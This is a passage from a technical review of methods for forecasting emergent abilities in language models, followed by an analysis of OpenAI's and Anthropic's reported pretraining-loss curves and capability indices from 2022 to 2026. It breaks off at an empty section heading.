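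Other jumps depend on how an agent gets its training data. When Wang and colleagues trained robot controllers on a fixed set of recorded experience, so that better agents could not gather better data, they found little evidence that deeper networks performed better. A language model trained on a fixed collection of text has a similar restriction. Reinforcement learning removes it, because the model learns from its own attempts. Sudden losses like those in hide-and-seek cannot occur on a fixed benchmark, because they require an opponent that is also learning.

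## Attempts to predict emergent abilities in advance

Since 2023, several research groups have looked for better ways to forecast emergent abilities than extrapolating the scores of small models. If one of these methods works, scores may still rise steeply, but developers will know roughly when to expect the rise.

### Fits and forecasts

A fit is a formula that matches known results. Fits are easy to obtain because a formula with enough adjustable constants can match almost any set of points. A forecast states a result before anyone knows it. Most studies use a held-out test, which falls between the two. Researchers fit a formula to the results of small models, then compare its predictions with the results of larger models that already exist. This shows whether the formula extrapolates, but the researchers may have chosen the formula or the tasks after seeing the larger models' results.

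Howe applies a stricter standard to abilities that appear within a training run. A forecaster must fix every constant in advance, give a range for the timing, and count false alarms on networks that cannot learn the ability. Howe's own rule tracks attention to the preceding token, which forms before induction. Once the attention score reaches 0.10, the rule predicts that induction will appear 825 to 1,125 steps later. The prediction was correct for all ten new networks with a different width and sparser repetition in their data, and for nine of ten trained on a new artificial language.

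A rule based on the training loss predicted the order in which the networks would gain the ability as well as Howe's rule did. But it typically gave only 50 steps of warning, compared with 975 for Howe's rule.

Halving the learning rate later turned out to more than double the fixed interval, so the interval depended on the training settings. Howe replaced it with a proportional rule, in which induction appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning sign appears. This rule passed a further blind test on five networks. These results concern one ability with a known mechanism in two-layer networks, and few forecasts of what a larger model will do have met the same standard.

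### GPT-4's coding score

In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's loss and its results on a subset of the HumanEval programming problems. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, describe the coding forecast as a power law for the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is the chance that a program written by the model solves the problem.

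Averaging the logarithms of solve rates gives more weight to progress on hard problems. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. If the second rate doubles to 2%, the ordinary average rises only from 25.5% to 26%, while the average logarithm rises from −2.65 to −2.30. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method cannot predict when a model will first solve a problem that all the smaller ones always fail.

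OpenAI also showed a case where extrapolation would have failed. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on hindsight neglect, a test that asks whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out. GPT-4 reversed this trend. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI did not fully disclose its forecasting method and that OpenAI acknowledged it could not predict some abilities.

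### Measuring success rates far below 1%

Hu and colleagues developed an open method, PassUntil, for tasks on which small models seem to score zero. The model keeps generating answers to a question until r of them are correct. If this takes K attempts, then

estimated success rate = r / K

With r = 2 and K = 40,000, the estimate is 0.005%. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and usually stopped after 100,000 attempts.

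To extrapolate, they used the same kind of formula as Schaeffer and colleagues had used for exact match:

success rate ≈ exp(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants fitted to the task. Each tenfold increase in size then shrinks the negative logarithm of the success rate by the same proportion. In the following made-up case, PassUntil measures the first two rates and the formula gives the rest.

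| Parameters | Success rate | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, with one attempt at each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.001% | 99.9% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1 billion | 1.6% | 20% |
| 10 billion | 8.3% | 0.02% |
| 100 billion | 22% | almost none |

An ordinary test would probably give zero for both of the smallest models, which leaves nothing to extrapolate.

Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the results of one with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and measured 5.990%. Their other predictions were less exact. For a second series of models, trained on different data, they predicted 4.40% on HumanEval and measured 4.28%. On a task where the model names a film from a row of emoji, they predicted 0.31% and measured 0.26%. The extrapolation was also short, since the largest model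 had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and about 2.6 times its compute.

Some abilities improved faster than the formula allows. On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from the prompt, the rate of improvement increased with model size. Hu and colleagues could fit these curves afterwards but did not predict them. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition show a similar acceleration, and two power laws fit them better than one.

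They proved that a need for several steps cannot explain the acceleration if success on each step follows the formula, because the step that improves most slowly increasingly limits overall performance. They suggest instead that a model has several mechanisms for the same task, and that one that improves slowly with size accounts for most of the performance of small models until a faster-improving one overtakes it. Curves based on two mechanisms fit the data better, but they also had more adjustable constants, so the better fit is weak support. If the explanation is right, even very precise measurements of small models could miss a coming rise, because the faster-improving mechanism contributes too little to detect.

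PassUntil is also unsuitable for multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would hide any small improvement.

### Shared factors across public models

A single model family usually has only three to five sizes, which is too few to show the shape of a steep curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined results from 77 public models in 21 families. Models that do well on one standard benchmark tend to do well on others, so three combinations of the scores account for about 97% of the variation across eight benchmarks. The first is close to an overall average and accounts for nearly 80%. The other two mostly reflect reasoning and programming.

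Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve from these factors, S₁ to S₃, to accuracy on a harder task:

ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

They assume that model families need different amounts of compute to reach the same factor values, but that the same curve relates those values to accuracy in every family. Every model therefore provides a data point for fitting that curve.

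To test the curve, they fitted it to 47 models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the scores of 30 models with more. They tried four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the compute limit to a quarter of that level because too many of the smaller models were already nearly perfect. The factors predicted the rises accurately, and much better than compute alone. A similar curve fitted to weaker models predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out tasks over many steps as an agent. However, they held out only the top models on each of the two agent benchmarks, so this result rests on very few cases.

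Ruan and colleagues also forecast the scores of future models, publishing their formulas in May 2024 and promising to check them after four months. By 1 September they had collected 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the formulas had accurately predicted the models' scores. Of the forecasts for larger models discussed here, this is the clearest case of one published before the models it was tested on.

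The formulas use a model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so nobody could apply them to a new model until it had been trained and tested. To forecast from compute alone, one would also have to know how efficiently the new model family turns compute into higher scores. The forecast also did not cover any new ability, since existing models could already do all four tasks in May 2024.

### Fine-tuning small models on the task

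If every available model scores at chance, there may be no trend to extrapolate. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* deals with this by training small models on the task itself, which makes the ability appear in weaker models. More fine-tuning data moves the threshold further. The researchers described the pattern with two formulas:

accuracy = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

E = k × (ln D)^α + C

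Here L is the model's loss before fine-tuning, B is its accuracy below the threshold, A is how steeply accuracy rises, E is the loss at which the rise begins, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The constants k, α and C are estimated from the data.

Suppose the ability appears at a loss of 2.1 after fine-tuning on 4,000 examples, 2.0 with 1,000 and 1.9 with 250. If α is 1, each fourfold cut in data lowers the threshold by 0.1. A model that sees only five examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning, would then need a loss of about 1.6.

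The researchers fitted the formulas to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the predictions against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true threshold, and the predictions for all four tasks did. They then removed the most capable of the partly trained versions to see how early they could have made the forecast. The last column assumes that compute grows fourfold a year.

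| Task | Furthest successful forecast, in compute | Time ahead |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 6 months |

An error of 0.1 in the loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. The researchers also made a forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which the best Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 lower than that model's. By Llama 2's scaling law, that would take about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast because no larger model had been trained on the same data.

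### Easy and hard questions

A flat average can hide opposite trends. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted the questions by how well the models below the threshold had answered them. They used a continuous score based on the probability of the right option. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose. On the easiest ones it rose, fell and then rose again. These made-up scores for two equally large groups show how the trends can cancel:

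| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 40 | 15 | 27.5 |
| Second | 45 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Third | 42 | 13 | 27.5 |
| Largest | 55 | 25 | 40 |

The average starts to climb once both groups improve together.

One of Wu and Lo's hard questions suggests why models might get worse at first. It asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, small models preferred an option that would be right without the word "doesn't" and gave the correct option the lowest probability. A model that has learned some physics but misses the negation can do worse than random guessing.

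Wu and Lo tried to forecast the rise in accuracy by fitting separate curves to performance on the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, using only models below the threshold. They extended both curves, averaged them and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise, while a single S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy did not.

The test used held-out data, but Wu and Lo designed it with considerable hindsight. They located the threshold by eye using results from larger models, and they chose a curve with one bend for hard questions and a more flexible one for easy questions because they had already seen those patterns. Someone with only the small models' results would not have known where to put the threshold or which curves to use. The method may still be useful as a warning, since opposite trends on easy and hard questions show that models are changing even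 while the overall score is flat.

### Why benchmark scores are hard to extrapolate

Multiple-choice accuracy depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, identify this as a reason such scores are hard to predict. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and each wrong option 0.01, with the rest going to words that are not options. It answers correctly. A larger model gives the right option 0.3 but one wrong option 0.4, so it answers incorrectly, even though the probability of the right option has risen fifteenfold. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options on each question will change. This limits how much the smooth measures favoured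 by the metric critique can help predict accuracy.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores improved in a regular way as the loss fell on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse, moved up and down, were very noisy, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

The trend also depended on the details of the experiment. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one group's models but improved smoothly in another's, although the two groups used some of the same training text. On CoQA, a question-answering task, one training dataset seemed better than another when researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

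Lourie, Hu and Cho called a task regular only if its score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They counted a smooth S-shaped rise as irregular, even though Ruan and colleagues were able to extrapolate such rises, so the figure of 39% is not the share of tasks that could have been predicted.

### Accuracy predicted directly from compute

Krajewski and colleagues responded to such doubts with a simpler method. Many forecasters first predict a model's loss, or the probability of the correct answer, and then convert it into accuracy. Errors in the first step carry over into the second. Krajewski and colleagues instead fitted accuracy directly to compute:

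−ln Q = A / C^α

where C is training compute, A and α are constants for each benchmark, and Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. On a four-option test, for example, an accuracy of 40% gives a Q of 0.2. Apart from the rescaling, this is Hu and colleagues' formula with compute in place of the number of parameters.

They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and tested it on models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. The two-step methods often fitted the smaller models better than the direct one did, but had about three times its error in a comparison on held-out models, so a close fit is poor evidence that a formula will forecast well.

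These results conflict with those of Lourie, Hu and Cho less than they seem to. All the models in the main experiment had the same design and training mixture, and when fitting the formula, the researchers left out any model that scored within five points of chance. The formula therefore describes how an ability grows once it has appeared, but not when it will appear. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on web text alone, scores on mathematics and coding stayed at chance.

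Even a reliable relation between compute and accuracy may shift as training methods improve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested this with thousands of public models. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a score that 98% of the resulting fine-tuned models would not exceed. They fitted this limit to models from one period and checked it against models from the next period, usually three months long.

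On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was the hardest mathematics problems, where more later models than expected exceeded the limit. Later models could score higher with the same pretraining compute, but the study does not separate the effects of newer base models, better data and better fine-tuning.

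The stability is less impressive than it seems, because a limit set far too high would put 100% of models below it, which is also within two points of 98%. Zhang and colleagues partly address this with a second measure that penalizes such limits. But a limit that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for their S-shaped curve. They also tested the curve only at levels of compute for which they already had models, so the study does not show what a larger model would do.

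### Giving small models part of the answer

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get useful scores from models that fail a test completely. They give each model some help and measure how its accuracy changes with the amount of help and with its size. The simplest methods show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. When half the words of the solution were visible, models trained with only 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7% on GSM8K. Without help, models of the same family stayed near zero up to about 10²² FLOPs.

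Apart from a floor and a ceiling, the formula they fit is

ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = β₁ log₁₀ C + β₂H + β₃

where C is compute and H is the amount of help. If β₁ is 1.5 and β₂ is 6, for example, increasing H by 0.25 has the same effect as ten times more compute. To forecast a larger model's ordinary score, one sets C to its compute and H to zero.

Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the third method to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times more compute. Their prediction was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the smaller models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. If compute grows fourfold a year, a thousandfold increase takes about five years, which is much more warning than the 6 to 13 months that fine-tuning gave.

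The simpler methods also worked on several families of fine-tuned models. An ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would solve nearly all of a set of competition mathematics problems. That model solved 12%, and the forecast based on hints was off by 3 percentage points. The average of the two simpler methods' forecasts was more accurate than the ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons.

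This is the strongest evidence so far that models scoring near zero can be used to predict when larger ones will succeed. But the large models already existed, so these were held-out tests, and only one of the five model families was designed for studying scale. Chance differences between training runs also affected the forecasts. When most compute levels had only one run, the average error on GSM8K was 10.2 points, and averaging several runs reduced it to 3.3. The method that gave the best long-range forecast also needs a suitable stronger model, and its forecasts were poor when that model came from the same family as the models being forecast.

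Berti and colleagues describe a related approach by Zhang and colleagues, who look for simpler tasks on which small models' scores correlate with a later ability. Both approaches use an easier version of the problem as a proxy for one that small models cannot yet do.

### Abilities nobody tests for

All of these methods start from a known task. PassUntil needs a way to check answers, fine-tuning needs training examples, and hints need worked solutions. None of them identifies which other tasks a larger model will be able to do.

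A forecast of the loss doesn't provide such a list either. In Lourie, Cho and colleagues' *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), scaling laws for the loss held for models with as few as 4 million parameters when the researchers searched thoroughly for good training settings. They could not estimate the law reliably from 16 combinations of settings at each model size, but their estimate was accurate with 256. They also cite evidence that the link Du and colleagues found between loss and ability holds across architectures if the training data is the same, though they note that it is often impossible to tell in advance which abilities a given loss will bring. A developer who knows the loss of a planned model can therefore infer its abilities from an existing model with the same loss and training data, but not if the planned model will have a lower loss than any existing model.

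New techniques add to the uncertainty. Ruan and colleagues used weak models to predict how much chain-of-thought prompting would help stronger ones with mathematics, but only after other researchers had invented the technique. Liu and colleagues came closer to covering untested abilities with their estimates for combined tasks, but they did not forecast the effects of later training.

Developers can write tests for the abilities that worry them most. For long tasks, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest letting a model start partway through another model's successful attempt, though they have not tried this. A forecast for AI research, the ability most relevant to takeoff, could use research problems that people or earlier models have already solved. The method would be harder to apply to problems no one can yet solve, because there would be no solution to draw hints from. Van Adrichem and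 colleagues expect suitable benchmarks to become harder to build as models improve.

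## Loss and capability trends of frontier models, 2022 to 2026

Frontier developers rarely publish their models' loss, so for years outsiders could not compare the loss of the most capable systems with their capabilities. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's figures since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Anthropic released its own curve on 4 December. These curves are more relevant to takeoff than most scaling graphs because they follow successive frontier models over calendar time.

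### OpenAI's figures

The figures are for base models, which have been pretrained on next-token prediction but have not yet had reinforcement learning or other further training. OpenAI tested each one on the same sample of its own code, which it kept out of the training data. Pachocki regards pretraining as the source of the models' intelligence and most other techniques as ways of "harnessing" it. He proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

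He also links particular abilities to particular loss values. The first two columns below follow Yang's (2026) summary in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. The other two are calculated from the loss.

| Loss | Abilities | Typical probability of the actual token | Probability of a 100-token text, relative to GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation | 37% | 1 |
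| 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective chain-of-thought reasoning | 40% | 3,000 |
| Just below 0.80 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics | 45% | 180 million |
| 0.76 | Solving long-standing open problems in mathematics | 47% | 10 billion |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | New abilities, not yet known (forecast) | 50% | 4 to 30 trillion |

OpenAI's loss values use natural logarithms, so the unit is nats per token (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The loss fell by 0.23 between GPT-3.5 and the model with a loss of 0.76. That makes a typical token e^0.23 ≈ 1.26 times as probable, and a typical 100-token text e^23 ≈ ten billion times as probable.

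The factor of ten billion depends heavily on the length of the text. It comes from compounding a 26% improvement per token over 100 tokens, and 200 tokens would square it. The calculation still shows that a small fall in average loss can make long, exact outputs far more likely.

The average may also hide larger changes. Much of any program, such as its closing brackets, is easy to predict, so the improvement probably comes from a minority of tokens. If a tenth of the tokens accounted for the whole fall of 0.23, their average loss would have dropped by 2.3, making them about ten times as probable on average.

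The floor, the part of the loss that no model could remove, is also uncertain. According to Yang, Pachocki concedes that nobody knows where it is, and that small reductions in loss may bring very large gains in intelligence as models approach it. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed a quarter of GPT-4's avoidable loss if the floor is 0.30, or 58% if it is 0.65.

### The break in early 2026

The loss of OpenAI's models fell faster after February 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 published models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model that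 also appears in OpenAI's data.

The factor of seven depends on the choice of lines. METR has since given a range of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet* (2026), a Swedish news report.

The earlier line also averages two very different periods. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and had nearly the same loss, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase. A single line from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76 would fall by 0.05 to 0.06 a year, and the 2026 rate is only about three times that.

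At the 2026 rate, one year brings as much improvement as seven years at the earlier rate. This is not a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, which requires a single advance far above the trend. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3, but several later models have contributed to it, and the published data do not show that any one model accounts for most of the fall.

### Explanations for the break

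OpenAI may have fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, calls this the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that the later GPT-6.2 Astra followed Spud by five or six months, while outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. That would have given OpenAI time to apply its backlog of research and use spare compute for a few successive increases in scale.

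Earlier evidence fits the first half of this account. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (January 2025) noted that scaling had run into difficulties since GPT-4 and no much larger models had appeared. Developers were turning instead to inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. If gw is right, the 2026 slope is a poor guide to later years, because a developer can use up a backlog only once.

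The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact. One of his concerns is that the test consists of code, which developers have emphasized more when training recent models. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the curve but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. A small sample is less of a problem for comparing models than for measuring any one of them, since every model is tested on the same text. But the sample could still be unrepresentative, because a model that improves at predicting one company's code may not improve at predicting text about biology or law.

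Some evidence weighs against Ord's concern about code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the perplexity of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture. The three measures correlated strongly, and his results hardly depended on which he used. But his sample included no OpenAI base models, so it cannot show whether OpenAI's curve would have the same shape on other text.

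OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz raises the concern that the company's figures may not correct for it. Loss per token depends on how many tokens a text is split into. If GPT-4 splits a program into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.91, the total is 910 nats. A model that predicts the program equally well but splits it into 900 tokens has a loss of 1.01 per token. An uncorrected change of this kind would make later models look worse than they were, which could explain part of the plateau, but not a break in February 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again around then.

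The explanation that matters most for takeoff is that AI had begun to speed up AI research. According to Yang, Pachocki reports that AI is contributing ideas for pretraining algorithms, and he thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as early as 2027. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, who says that a large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from more efficient use of compute. Such gains would lower the loss even without larger training runs.

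Timing limits how much of the break AI assistance can explain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, guesses that algorithmic progress takes three to six months to show up in pretrained models. If so, any AI help that affected a model in February 2026 must have come from the systems of August to November 2025, which could already write a great deal of code. The much stronger models of 2026 arrived too late to have started the break, but they may have helped sustain it.

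The effect was also hard to measure at another company, Anthropic. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. dprkay notes that two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring as a factor, and that one favoured a non-AI cause that Anthropic redacted.

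### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it because pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, his main evidence is that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly improved the models' benchmark scores but hardly changed their loss.

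According to Yang, Pachocki had conceded that chain-of-thought reasoning can greatly improve what a model achieves without lowering its perplexity, and that perplexity does not correspond directly to performance on practical tasks.

Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though METR finds the change less clear than at OpenAI. Techkoll reports METR's suggestion that this is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the earlier period, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. This supports gw's explanation, since a company that had not fallen behind would have less catching up to do. It also suggests that the sevenfold acceleration was partly specific to OpenAI. The sizes of the two declines are not directly comparable because the companies tested their models on different data.

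### Capability indices

If loss began to fall much faster in 2026, one might expect benchmark scores to have risen faster too. A single benchmark is a poor test of this because the best models soon approach its maximum score. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so a new model can earn a higher score by doing well on harder tests.

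Epoch AI found that the best score on this index rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering. A separate Epoch AI analysis estimated a 90% acceleration starting in April 2024. Both dates fall midway through the plateau in OpenAI's loss. The fastest growth in ability up to that point therefore came while pretraining was contributing very little, at least at OpenAI.

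The index shows no matching break in 2026. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. If the two scores are on the same scale, the record rose by 20 points in a year, moderately faster than before. A sevenfold acceleration would have meant a rise of about 100 points.

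METR's own capability index, MCI, shows no matching break either. In a short research note on 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested that a model's score depends on both its base model and how effectively it uses additional output tokens, for example by reasoning for longer. ECI and MCI both allow models to use output tokens flexibly. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly through better use of tokens during the plateau and more through pretraining afterwards. For example, if pretraining added 2 points a year in the first period and 9 in the second, while better use of tokens added 12 and then 5, the index would rise by 14 points a year throughout, even though pretraining's contribution more than quadrupled.

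This would reconcile the curves, but it requires one source of progress to slow at about the time the other speeds up. That need not be a coincidence if a company moves researchers and compute from one to the other. METR presents the idea only as a possible explanation, and it reviews notes like this one less thoroughly than its reports.

The index could also obscure a change. dprkay suggests that ECI may tend to produce straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do. Its units have no independent meaning, so a rise from 154 to 174 is not necessarily the same increase in ability as a rise from 134 to 154. Epoch AI also did not find the 2024 acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

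A break in the field-wide trend can come from a single company. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), another LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist separates ECI by developer. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once and then led the field, so the two doublings did not compound into a fourfold increase in the field's rate. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies sped up because they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic did so later. If so, the later break is only weak evidence that AI coding agents had started to accelerate research.

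A jump is hard to distinguish from a steeper trend, even within one company's models. METR's graph of a version of ECI for Anthropic's models shows a trend in which the rate of improvement roughly doubles. dprkay redrew the graph and found that the data also fit well if ability jumped with Claude Mythos, a line of models above Anthropic's earlier Opus series, and then grew at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR's assessment is evidence against a jump with no change of slope, but the points are few and their error bars are wide. Only the version with a jump would involve the kind of step that a discontinuous takeoff requires, and the graph does not show which version is right.

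### Time horizons

METR's other main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's had reached 4 hours 50 minutes by January 2026, when METR researcher David Rein discussed the method on the podcast AXRP (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026).

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a later update, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or more than tenfold growth a year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still getting better at work relevant to AI research, but that their abilities were becoming harder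 to measure.

A simple version of METR's statistical model shows why growth in time horizons looks explosive. If t is the human time a task takes, the model assumes that

ln(success rate / failure rate) = α − β × log₂ t

where α is the ability of the AI system and β is how much harder tasks become with each doubling in length. The success rate is 50% when t = 2^(α/β). Each equal increase in α therefore multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, and steady growth in ability on this scale becomes exponential growth in hours.

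Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption that each doubling in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. They re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks, replacing log₂ t with a flexible curve fitted to the data. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks that take a person half an hour were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take a few minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

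Suppose each doubling in task length adds 0.2 units of difficulty on the flat stretch and 1 unit for longer tasks, and that AI gains one unit of ability every six months. Its time horizon would go from 2 to 30 minutes in less than five months. The next fifteenfold increase, to seven and a half hours, would take almost two years. Someone who looked only at time horizons would see a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, even though ability on the difficulty scale had grown at a constant rate.

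Schaeffer and colleagues identified the same problem in benchmark scores, but here it appears in a measure that is already continuous. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are about six doublings apart, and nearly half of those doublings lie on the flat stretch. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could have come from models crossing it. Recent models have horizons well above 30 minutes, where each doubling reflects a larger gain, so the flat stretch cannot explain the continued fast growth in horizons since then. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential growth.

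The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human completion times, some of which are rough estimates because nobody completed the task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the people timed on the hardest tasks were also the most skilled, the doubling time could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler had no data to test that.

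### Ability at a fixed loss

Ivanov's study of open-weight models offers a direct estimate of how much progress the loss leaves out. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and fitted a formula of the form

ECI = a − b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date in years)

He adjusted the log-perplexities to remove the effect of tokenizer differences. He estimated the constant c, the yearly gain in ECI among models with equally good base models, at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period. Ability at a fixed loss therefore grew about 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier.

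The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in ECI, but the estimate comes from only 19 models, and its confidence interval runs from 35% to 75%. Release date is also a proxy for everything that improves with time, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better training data. Ivanov doubts that the figure necessarily applies to closed models, or to a world where developers had to stop lowering the loss and put all their effort into other methods.

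The result seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that small models with the same loss have about the same abilities. However, Du and colleagues' models shared one architecture and training mixture and had no further training, while Ivanov's came from different developers and had been trained to reason. The effect was probably stronger at OpenAI, since GPT-5.2 was much better than GPT-4 at almost the same loss. Low loss is also not strictly necessary for capability. Ivanov observes that a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable.

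### Which abilities appear at which loss

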